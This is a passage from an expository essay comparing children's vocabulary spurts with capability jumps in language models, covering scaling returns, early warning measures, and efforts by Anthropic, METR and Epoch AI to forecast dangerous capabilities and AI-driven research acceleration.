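| 3 million | 2.64 | 20% | 0.18 |
| 6 million | 2.11 | 20% | 0.07 |
| 12 million | 1.69 | 20% | 0.03 |

"Constant returns" is therefore a slightly misleading name. Each doubling of the text removes the same share of the remaining removable loss, but the benefit of each additional word falls steeply. Each halving of that loss requires multiplying the total amount of text by nearly nine. This helps explain why developers need enormous collections of text.

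Frank also calculated a proportional return for children, which increased with age, partly because of his formula. He defined a child's loss on a word as −ln P, where P is the probability that she says it, so the proportional return for a single word is κ × (1 − P) ÷ (−ln P). If κ is 1, this rises from 0.21 when P is 1% to 0.95 when P is 90%, even though the child is a pure accumulator. If κ is 12, it rises from 2.6 to 11.4.

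Frank points out that a learner's returns could rise somewhat without acceleration, but would never exceed 1. The evidence for acceleration is therefore that children's returns go well above 1. How far above 1 they go depends on κ, which could be high just because children start saying words abruptly.

### New facts in larger models

The GPT-2 models are tiny by current standards, and models that learn from so little text barely understand it. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) trained a GPT-2 model of the same size on 2.8 million tokens of speech from 20 families. The model chose the grammatical sentence 67% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It scored 50.5% on a test of whether it could apply what is true of a category to a new member of that category. A model like this may know too little for its knowledge to help it learn.

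Larger models have been through far more training, and researchers can test directly whether that training makes them better learners. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tested this on OLMo, a model whose developers have published its checkpoints and training data. They resumed training from checkpoints that had trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and inserted passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars. After each passage, they measured how much the probability of the correct phrase had risen in sentences that tested the new fact.

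This experiment resembles the adoption study because both compare how fast learners at different stages learn unfamiliar material. The later checkpoints had no significant advantage over the earlier ones, whereas the four-year-olds had a large advantage over the infants. At every stage, each exposure made the fact more probable to the model, and part of that gain then faded until the next exposure. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model's parameters late in training, which could have hidden an improvement. The researchers repeated the test with adjustments of the same size at all three stages and again found no significant advantage for the later checkpoints.

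Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, trained OLMo checkpoints further on biomedical text and on passages from the same set of invented facts. Checkpoints from late in pretraining learned less of the new material than earlier ones and forgot more of what they had already learned.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a model comes to rely on a smaller and smaller part of its memory, so new facts keep overwriting the same places. To test this, they artificially made some of the little-used parts more active. The altered models learned more and forgot less, but did not match an earlier checkpoint that used its memory equally broadly.

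Models also need many exposures to learn a fact, whereas a preschooler can repeat "ibex" after one trip to the zoo. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) trained models with 360 million parameters on text containing invented facts. The models' accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, quickly up to about 300 and then more slowly until it levelled off near 1,000.

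These experiments used facts instead of words, and the largest OLMo model had only 7 billion parameters. But their results agree with those from GPT-2, and they cover training on tens of thousands of times as much text. Chang, Park and colleagues did find that the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, gained more from each exposure than the one with 1 billion.

### Learning a word from the prompt

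Language models can also learn without any change to their parameters. Through in-context learning, a model picks up a pattern in its prompt and uses it to continue the text. For example, if a prompt contains three sentences with an unfamiliar verb, a capable model can write a fourth. The induction heads described earlier are one mechanism for this. They form partway through training, so in this sense training does enable a model to learn more from each new word.

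Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, tried to teach this skill with an amount of text closer to what a child hears. They used a form of meta-learning, which means practising on many small learning tasks to get better at learning. Each task had five sentences that used the same word, with a placeholder substituted for that word. The model had to predict each sentence from the ones before it. It practised on 7,790 words, and its training text was 5.8 million tokens of speech to children, roughly what a child hears in a year.

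The researchers tested the model on words it had never practised. They gave it four example sentences for each of four words, then a new sentence, and measured which word's examples made the new sentence most probable. The model was right 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Meta's Llama-3 8B, which was trained on vastly more text, scored 71%. Some of this success may have come from matching topics, since sentences that share a word are often about the same topic.

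Wang and colleagues also gave Llama the same kind of practice, and its score rose from 71% to 79%. On a harder test, where it had to tell from one unrelated example whether a new word was, say, a noun or a verb, its score rose from 64% to 83%. Guessing would give 50%. The practice changed only the model's internal codes for the placeholder and for the marker between sentences, so the model must already have had most of the ability, and the practice mainly gave it a better way to use it.

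These results make it less likely that fast word learning requires a maturing brain. Practice at learning words was enough to produce it in a small network with no built-in knowledge of language. The shape bias is thought to help children in a similar way, since it also depends on experience with earlier words.

But in-context learning doesn't yet match what children do. The models in this study learned one word at a time, from text alone, and stored none of it in their parameters. A child who learns "ibex" on Saturday can build on it the following week, while a model that learns it from a prompt starts the next conversation without it unless someone supplies the examples again. Wang and colleagues also didn't measure whether their model needed fewer and fewer examples as practice went on, which is what acceleration would mean here.

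### Explanations that need an improving learner

Explanations of the vocabulary spurt based on the naming insight, the shape bias, maturation, or Mayor and Plunkett's improving learner all require children to learn more from later experience than from earlier experience. Researchers have looked for a general improvement of this kind in language model pretraining, by studying how small models learn common words and how larger models learn new facts, and have not found it. The vocabulary spurt therefore gives us no reason to expect that a language model will start to learn faster from ordinary text once it knows enough.

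Explanations that don't require the learner to improve, such as McMurray's accumulator or a threshold measure, are unaffected. Individual abilities can still appear abruptly, as copying did in the Pythia models, while the average amount learned from each new word stays the same. One skill may also make another easier to learn without making the model learn faster in general.

The finding also applies only within a single training run. The larger OLMo model gained more from each exposure, so a company that builds a bigger model every year could see each one learn more per word than the last, even though no model learns more per word as its own training continues.

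## Can finer measures give warning before a capability appears?

A checklist counts a word only once a child says it, and an exact-match test gives a model no credit until the whole answer is right. If learners make progress before that point, a finer measure might detect it and show roughly when the ability will appear. Psychologists have looked for early signs in children for decades. AI researchers have proposed several since 2022, and by 2026 some researchers had checked their forecasts against later results.

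### Words that learners half know

In *The Active Role of Partial Knowledge in Cross-Situational Word Learning*, Yurovsky, Fricker and colleagues tested whether people know anything about words they get wrong. They asked university students to learn invented names for 24 odd-looking objects. Each slide showed two objects while two names played, with no indication of which name belonged to which object. The students could work out the pairs only by noticing which names and objects repeatedly occurred together. Afterwards, they heard each name and tried to pick its object out of all 24.

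The next round was harder, with 18 names and four objects on every slide. For one group, half of these names were ones the student had just got wrong, and for another, all 18 were new. The first group identified 56% of the objects and the second 27%, while guessing would give about 6%. So the students had partly learned some of the names that a test would count as unknown. The first group also did better on the names that were new to both groups (51% against 27%), presumably because partly knowing some objects on a slide narrows down what the other names could mean.

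Familiarity alone does not explain the advantage. A third group met the same names and objects in the first round, but half of the names were not consistently paired with any object. When those names returned in the second round, this group scored 27%. The groups had only 23, 10 and 10 students, all adults, so the study shows that partial word knowledge can exist and help, but it does not show how much of it toddlers have.

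In toddlers, the most obvious precursor of speech is understanding. Benedict's infants understood 50 words about five months before they could say 50. In *Improving the robustness of infant lexical processing speed measures*, parents reported that their infants understood about 280 words on average and said about 57, so a typical infant in the study understood more than 200 words that they didn't yet say. This gap is good evidence that infants will say many more words, but it doesn't show which ones they will start saying next month.

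A prerequisite can also be in place without the ability it supports. Stager and Werker found in 1997 that young children who can tell similar sounds apart don't automatically use the difference when they learn words. *Continuous developmental change can explain discontinuities in word learning* uses this finding as an example of an apparent break that continuous improvement could produce. Anyone who took hearing the difference as a sign that a child was ready to use it would have predicted the ability too early.

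### How quickly children recognise words

Psychologists can also measure how well a child knows a word by tracking where the child looks. In the usual experiment, a child sees two pictures, such as a ball and a shoe, and hears "Look at the ball!" If the child is looking at the shoe, the researchers time how long the child takes to look at the ball. They also measure what share of the time the child looks at the right picture. Most of these experiments use words that children of that age already understand, so they measure how fluently a child handles familiar words. That fluency could also help the child learn new words. A child who recognises "ball" quickly in "Can you put the ball in the crate?" has a better chance of working out what "crate" means.

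Frank, Marchman and colleagues pooled 26 data sets of this kind in *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, published in July 2026. The data sets covered 2,555 English-speaking children between six months and six years old. As children got older, their word recognition gradually became faster, more accurate and more consistent, on average.

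Fourteen of the data sets included vocabulary checklists. The table shows how each measure correlated with the number of words a child said. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the published correlations, which come from partly different groups of children.

| Measure | Correlation with words said | After allowing for age |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.72 | – |
| Share of time looking at the right picture | 0.51 | about 0.3 |
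| Reaction time | −0.33 | about −0.1 |

Age accounts for most of the link between reaction time and vocabulary, since older children both recognise words faster and say more of them. The true link is probably stronger than the table shows, because each session gave an average of only five or six usable reaction times, and noisy measurements weaken correlations.

Studies that follow children over time are more relevant to forecasting. In the growth curves of *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, children who recognised words faster at the start had larger vocabularies at later ages. Initial speed predicted how early a child's curve rose, but its estimated effect on how steeply the curve rose was close to zero, even when the researchers compared each child with others of the same age. Recognition speed therefore gives some indication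 of which children will be ahead, but none of whether their vocabularies will grow abruptly. Even this result rests on limited data, since the researchers had vocabulary records for less than a tenth of the sample at each later time point.

Earlier studies of recognition speed gave mixed results. In one, speed at 18 months predicted language and cognitive test scores at age eight, even after the researchers allowed for vocabulary size. Another found that speed was linked to whether late talkers caught up with their peers. The link between speed and vocabulary was inconsistent across several later studies, and in *Improving the robustness of infant lexical processing speed measures* it fell just short of statistical significance.

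### A group's average and a single child

A correlation can be reliable across thousands of children and still be of little use for predicting one child's vocabulary. If reaction times and vocabularies both follow bell curves, then with a correlation of −0.33, a child one standard deviation faster than average has a larger vocabulary than a child one standard deviation slower than average about 69% of the time. Among children of the same age, the figure is about 57%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Yet in a comparison of a thousand such fast children with a thousand slow ones, the fast group would almost certainly have the larger average vocabulary.

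In Frank's repeated checklists, too, the growth rate shared by all children improved the forecasts, but adding each child's own rate did not improve them further.

Forecasts for neural networks have this problem too. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a researcher could have predicted the share of successful training runs much better than the outcome of any one run. A company that trains its largest model only once needs to predict the outcome of that run.

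### Progress inside a network before the jump

The best-known example of hidden progress in a network comes from grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts getting new ones right. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied grokking in a small transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113.

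They began with the finished network and worked out its method. Adding on a clock face works by turning a hand, so that four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. The network did something similar. It represented each number as an angle on a few circles, combined the angles, and read the answer from the result. Nanda and colleagues then used this knowledge to measure progress at earlier checkpoints in two ways:

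- They kept only the parts of the network's output that belonged to these circles and measured the loss on what remained. This loss began to fall well before the network got new sums right.
- They removed those parts and measured the loss on the training sums. This loss rose as the network came to depend on the circles instead of on memorised answers.

The general method therefore formed gradually while accuracy on new sums stayed low. Accuracy jumped near the end, as training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the method.

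This is strong evidence that a sudden gain can follow a long period of steady internal change. But the measure is hard to use as a warning, because an observer halfway through training wouldn't have known which parts of the output to keep. Nanda and colleagues identified the circles from the finished network, and a network trained from a different seed may use different ones. The network was also tiny and learned a single task with a neat mathematical solution, which few abilities of large language models are likely to have.

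### Rare successes and early fine-tuning

Other methods need no knowledge of a model's internal workings. PassUntil, which Shengding Hu and colleagues published in 2024, repeatedly samples answers to a problem until some pass. If a model succeeds three times in 60,000 attempts, its estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000. Repeated sampling can detect a rise from that rate to 1 in 1,000, while a 100-question test would usually still give a score of zero.

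Hu and colleagues used this method on a series of small models to predict how well a model with 2.4 billion parameters would write code, before they trained it. They reported that the prediction was off by 0.05%. They also found cases in which success rose faster than the standard formula allowed, so a very fine measure doesn't guarantee a curve that is easy to extend.

The method needs about a million attempts to detect a success rate of one in a million, so checking the answers has to be automated. It also works badly when guessing often succeeds. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, so there are no rare successes to find.

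In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning models, or training them further on examples of a particular task, makes the jump occur in weaker models, and that more examples generally shift it further. They fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data, fitted a curve to how the jump shifted as the data increased, and extended the curve to estimate when models would make the jump without fine-tuning. On four established benchmarks, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

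A fourfold difference in compute is small, less than the gap between the two largest GPT-3 models. Fine-tuning also requires a good set of examples of the task, so someone must already have decided to look for that ability.

### Loss thresholds and wrong answers

A loss threshold could be a simpler warning sign, because loss is predictable and a developer who knew the threshold could estimate when the ability would appear. In 2024, Du and colleagues reported a threshold of about 2.2 for certain exam questions and maths problems, but they found it by testing models that had already crossed it. If every existing model fails a task, a developer knows only that the threshold is below the lowest loss so far.

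A threshold also may not carry over from one developer's models to another's. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities even if they differ in size and design, but only if they were trained on the same data. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 models from six families by their loss on general web text and by their scores on six hard reasoning tests. The models had different training data and methods, and the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.36.

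Schaeffer and colleagues identified a further obstacle in 2024 for multiple-choice tests, where the model's choice also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose the right option starts at 1% and doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, while a wrong option stays at 4%. The model begins to answer correctly once compute has grown more than a hundredfold. If the wrong option's probability also doubles each time, the model keeps choosing it. The right option follows the same smooth trend in both cases, so a forecaster can't tell from that trend alone which will happen.

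### Following an expert's solution

Patel and colleagues look for a measure as smooth as the loss but specific to a task. They give a model a complete solution written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model. At each token, they compare the model's prediction with the expert's next token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to many of the expert's steps, and to more of them as training continues.

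They used ten statistics. One was whether the expert's token was among the model's top five predictions. Another was the gap between the probabilities of the model's most probable token and the expert's token, which takes account of wrong answers as well as right ones. They also weighted the tokens in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare ones, which made 80 measures.

In the main forecasting test, Patel and colleagues used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, a public model with 7 billion parameters, to predict its scores after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. For each benchmark, they chose the measure that had been easiest to extrapolate within the early period. They compared their forecasts with others based on the loss or on the amount of training. The table gives the errors in percentage points for five of the ten benchmarks.

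| Benchmark | New measures | Loss | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The new measures had the smallest error on only five of the ten benchmarks. On two of the others, ARC Easy and OpenBookQA, a simpler method was almost exactly right, so Patel and colleagues are too generous to their own forecasts when they call them comparable there. The main advantage of the new measures is that they avoided large errors. Their worst error was about 7 points, compared with 13 for each of the other methods. For someone who wants a warning, avoiding large errors is probably more useful than having the smallest error on every benchmark.

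These forecasts all come from one training run and cover standard multiple-choice tests. Hard reasoning tests are a more important case, because early checkpoints often do so badly on them that their scores can't be told apart. For these tests, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the measures to about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of each measure's range, but they didn't forecast the scores. No single measure worked best everywhere. The best one for ranking the 18 models had an average correlation of 0.62 with their scores, even though they chose it using all the scores. A combination of many measures reached 0.81 on tests that weren't used in the selection.

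### How far a trend reaches

A forecast can also fail because of how researchers train the small models it is based on. *Small-Scale Experiments*, from October 2026, fitted a trend in the loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. The results depended heavily on hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as how far each step moves the parameters. When the researchers tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no trend. With 64 they saw a rough trend, and it became accurate only with 256.

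Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of settings. The share of combinations of settings that came close to the best possible loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tries only a few combinations will therefore tend to underrate its smallest models and get the slope of the trend wrong.

Forecasts from even careful trends held only across roughly a tenfold increase in model size, which is a much larger increase in compute if the training text grows in proportion. Estimates from separate sets of 128 runs per size agreed closely near the data but diverged further out. They differed mainly in their values for the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The losses of small models are too far above the floor to measure it well. These forecasts are also only of the loss, so predicting an ability adds uncertainty about how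 that ability depends on the loss.

Developers adapt the same base model in many ways after its main training, and the results vary widely. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated the scores attainable with a given amount of compute instead of predicting one model's score. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve that 98% of the adapted models should fall below. They fitted it to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, usually about three months later.

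On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the 98% target. Since the target leaves only 2% of models above the curve, an error of two points could mean twice as many models above it as expected. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

Maths was the main exception. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score that developers could expect from a model with 13 billion parameters. On a set of difficult maths problems, this score rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data, which run from 2022 to 2026. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecast based on model size alone would have missed nearly all of the improvement in maths, because that improvement came from better training methods.

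The tests also covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had already used. They show how well the curve predicts what developers will achieve with those amounts in the next few months, but not how well it predicts what a much larger model will be able to do.

### The order in which skills appear

If complex skills always came after their components, the components would be useful warning signs. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tested this with 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones, using models from four families with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. For example, one simple task turns "run" into "running", another puts a word in capitals, and a composite task combines them to turn "run" into "RUNNING". The researchers dated each skill to the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed a fixed level.

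The models learned the skills in a similar order. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64, even when the models came from different developers. Copying came first, simple changes to words came before translation, and the harder reasoning and arithmetic tasks came late. The average correlation fell to about 0.5 when the researchers dated each skill by the point where a model reached a set fraction of its own best score. So the models tend to become competent at these tasks in the same order, but the order in which they approach their own limits varies more.

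Components were a less dependable sign. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the composite skill appeared no earlier than its components. In the other 22, it appeared before at least one of them, including three where it appeared before both. A developer who waited for every component to appear would have missed the arrival of the composite skill more than a quarter of the time.

The researchers also predicted the learning curve of a composite task without using the model's scores on that task. They based the prediction on the learning curves of other tasks, giving more weight to those where the model's internal activity was most similar. The average error was 7 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks for comparison, the error rose by an average of 13.5 points, so much of the information came from the model's progress on other composite tasks.

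However, the method estimates the score on the missing task from scores on other tasks at the same checkpoint, so it doesn't predict later scores. It also measures internal activity only on questions that the model answered correctly, so the model must already be able to do the task at least occasionally. The method could save a developer from testing every task, but it can't warn of an ability that the model has never shown.

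The shared order is more promising as a warning. The researchers suggest using it to check whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule. A developer could take the order from older models and watch for the skills that usually come just before the one of interest. But the developer couldn't tell from the order how long the wait would be, and the checkpoints in this study were about 20 billion tokens apart.

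### Choosing the measure in time

A precursor gives warning only if someone knows to measure it beforehand, and researchers found many of the precursors above by working backwards from the jump. Nanda and colleagues found the network's circles by studying the finished network, and Du and colleagues needed models that had already passed the threshold. Baherwani and colleagues identified the attention patterns behind copying by comparing the checkpoints just before and just after the ability appeared. Gopnik and Meltzoff had to date the naming spurt before they could say that exhaustive sorting began about a week before it.

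A sign found in hindsight can still help with the next learner if that learner develops in much the same way. This gives psychologists an advantage, because they know from earlier children which abilities are coming and have had decades to study what precedes them. But their measures of understanding and recognition speed predict group averages much better than they predict when a particular child's vocabulary will start to grow quickly.

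Language models resemble one another too, as the shared order of skills shows, so records of older models can help forecast, in newer models, abilities that the older ones eventually gained. If no model has yet shown an ability, forecasters have no earlier jump to study. They have to guess which components matter, and composite skills sometimes appear before their components do.

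## Forecasting dangerous capabilities from smooth trends

A precursor gives warning of one ability at a time. AI forecasts often start instead from broad measures that combine many abilities and rise fairly steadily from one model to the next. These trends are easy to extend, but safety decisions usually depend on particular abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon.

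### What a safety forecast has to deliver

A useful safety forecast gives notice, before a company trains or releases a model, that the model may cross a stated threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets thresholds of this kind. It explains in each model's system card, a report on the model's tests and risks, whether the model has crossed them. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, Anthropic considered three:

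- CB-1 covers help with making chemical or biological weapons of known kinds.
- CB-2 covers help with developing new ones.
- The AI research threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calls the acceleration dramatic only if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause.

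How much notice a forecast must give depends on how long it takes to respond. CSET describes an experiment in which RAND, a research organisation, had teams plan biological attacks with and without a language model. The model did not seem to help, but designing and running such trials took until almost a year after GPT-4's release. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic produced at least five new models, so a year-long trial would have been out of date before it ended. CSET adds that tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, and that new prompting methods can improve a finished model. A forecast therefore needs some margin.

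Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described the basic problem in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Developers can predict how far the loss will fall if they build a larger model, which encourages them to build it, but they can't predict which abilities it will have.

### Three smooth measures

The loss is the oldest of the smooth measures. A skill that matters for only a few tokens can appear without visibly changing it.

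The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on dozens of benchmarks into a single number for each model. It uses nearly the same equation that Frank used for children's checklists, with models in place of children and benchmarks in place of words:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Researchers estimate all these numbers together. Because capability and difficulty share a scale, they can compare an old model tested only on easy benchmarks with a new one tested only on hard ones.

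METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the third measure, the time horizon. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to do each task in a set, mostly software tasks. For each AI model, they use its successes and failures to fit a logistic curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

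| Measure | What goes into it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Prediction error on every token | Skills that few tokens depend on |
| ECI | Scores on many benchmarks | A large gain in one area and little change elsewhere |
| Time horizon | Success on timed tasks | Differences between tasks of equal length, and work that has no clear test of success |

All three are smoother than most individual benchmarks, but their slopes can still change. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer) came out, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. Someone who extended the slower trend for two years would have expected a gain of 12 points instead of 28.

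Growth in time horizons has sped up too. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 update, which has more long tasks, puts the current rate at about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. Over two years, the old rate multiplies the horizon by about 11 and the new one by about 100. Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration and found it in several, around the time reasoning models arrived. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

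An index can hide a large gain in one ability, as an internal Anthropic model shows. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment, notes that the model was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the index, or about a month of progress. Yet it scored well above Claude Mythos Preview's 54.8% on a test of whether it could stand in for the company's researchers. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic had not given the model many general skills because it was intended only for internal research. If so, the index was accurate as an average but a poor guide to the model's research ability.

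### Forecasts and results since 2025

The forecasting contests that CSET describes had mixed results, and so have later attempts to forecast the abilities of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale and colleagues extended the trend in models' competitive ratings over time and then estimated how those ratings related to scores on agent tests. They predicted that by early 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The best published result at the end of 2025 was about 81%. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, if anything, because their method left out recent gains from letting models run longer before answering.

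*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, which Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published the same month, deals with a different problem. A model may behave safely in a few thousand tests and still do something harmful once in millions of uses. Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful response, then measured how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added prompts. Extending that trend let them predict behaviour over up to a thousand times as many prompts. This is valuable before a release, but it applies only to wider use of one finished model and can't show what the next model will be able to do.

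The 2026 cases are harder to score because nobody had published a forecast for most of them. In the clearest case, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from public release in April 2026 because it could find and exploit software flaws. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that the cyber evaluations in the model's system card could be summed up as "yes", so the tests could no longer show how far the model had advanced. This case resembles the example CSET had used to explain why sudden gains are dangerous.

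The general trend gave little sign of it. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend of the public ECI. On Anthropic's own index, it was 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, which made it roughly five months early. Nobody could have told from either index that this model, rather than the one before or after it, would be too dangerous to release.

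Several biology tests have also stopped being informative. On a multiple-choice virology test, experts averaged 0.22, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not consider the differences between the models meaningful. Its decisions about CB-2 therefore rely heavily on experts who work with the model on open-ended problems and on graders who judge the resulting plans.

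For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, the graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model did not cross CB-2. However, he expects a step change from some future model and doubts that this kind of test will detect it in advance.

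The doubt seems justified, because feasibility, like a strict score, may hardly rise until a model solves the last few essential parts of a plan. Mowshowitz also asks what score would have crossed the threshold. Unless the company states that score beforehand, nobody can forecast when a model will reach it, or check afterwards whether the forecast was right.

Tests of autonomous research have run into a similar problem. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on its 38 hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged the model to be roughly on trend, and a little further information from Anthropic supported this. But a test too easy to measure a model's limit can't rule out that the model is well above the trend.

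By September, METR had found a more uneven pattern in Mythos 5.1. The model was above trend at quickly training a small language model on a fixed budget, where it could measure its progress as it went. But it was still below expert level in two tests that required more judgement. METR (2026) then found that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

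When tests can no longer set an upper limit on a model's capabilities, developers rely more on opinion. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic based its judgement about research automation mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR concluded that the survey was weak evidence and that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it.

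### A test for a bend in the trend

Anthropic added a formal test for acceleration to the system card for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The test uses AECI, the company's version of Epoch's index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It has four steps:

1. Keep only the models that set a new record on the index when they came out.
2. Choose one of these as a breakpoint.
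3. Fit one straight line to the scores before the breakpoint and another to the scores after it.
4. Divide the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one.

Anthropic repeated this with each of the three previous models as the breakpoint. The slope after the breakpoint was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it. The company also removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the result held. It then refitted the index at past release dates to check whether every new model had looked like a break at the time.

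The range is wide partly because of the method. Suppose a company releases a model every four months, each 4.5 points better than the last, until one scores 5.8 points above that trend. That single high score makes a line drawn from the previous model to the new one 2.3 times as steep as the old trend. A line starting two models back is 1.6 times as steep, and one starting three models back is 1.4 times as steep.

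That score could mean that progress is now faster, or that the company made one unusual advance and will continue at its old pace. Ganger and Brent faced a similar choice and tested how much better a curve with a spurt fitted each child's data than a curve without one, but Anthropic's ratio does not compare how well two curves fit. Scores at the top of the index are also uncertain, because few benchmarks are hard enough for the newest models.

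Later models could help distinguish a faster trend from a one-time shift. They should stay about the same distance above the old line if the shift happened once, and move further above it if the trend is faster. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was above the line by about the same margin as other recent models. It concluded that Mythos Preview had moved the line up once without permanently changing its slope.

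This is reasonable, but the data did not settle the question. If the slope had doubled in April, a model released five months later should have been nearly 6 points further above the old line. Anthropic's estimate for Mythos 5.1 was 161.98, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. The interval extends 7 points above the estimate, so it includes the faster trend.

Two months later, METR used the same index and came to a different conclusion. Its staff had spent more than eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates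 from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

Part of the disagreement may come from where each comparison starts. METR's faster period includes the arrival of Mythos Preview. Even if the underlying pace never changed, a one-time gain of 5.8 points in the middle of a year would raise that year's growth to 1.4–1.6 times the old rate, depending on how the line is fitted. That accounts for much, but not all, of METR's estimate.

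Outsiders can't settle the question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

### Whether AI-assisted research can bend a trend

AI models now help build their successors, so one model's abilities could make the next arrive sooner. This is leverage across a company's series of models, so Frank's finding about single training runs is not evidence against it.

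Anthropic did not think AI had caused the bend in April. The employees responsible for the main advances said they had made them without much help from AI. Several early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview also proved less impressive on closer inspection. Since Mythos Preview could not have helped much to create itself, its effect on research would show up only in later models.

The company also drew on a staff survey in which employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as without AI. Anthropic argued that overall progress had sped up less than twofold, because testing new ideas also takes computing power. It estimated that the productivity gain would have to be about ten times as large to double the pace of progress.

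These figures imply a strong bottleneck. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to some exponent. If doubling the pace takes a fortyfold gain in output, the exponent is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain multiplies the pace by only 1.3. If the exponent were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would double the pace and meet that part of the threshold. The conclusion depends at least as much on this exponent as on the survey.

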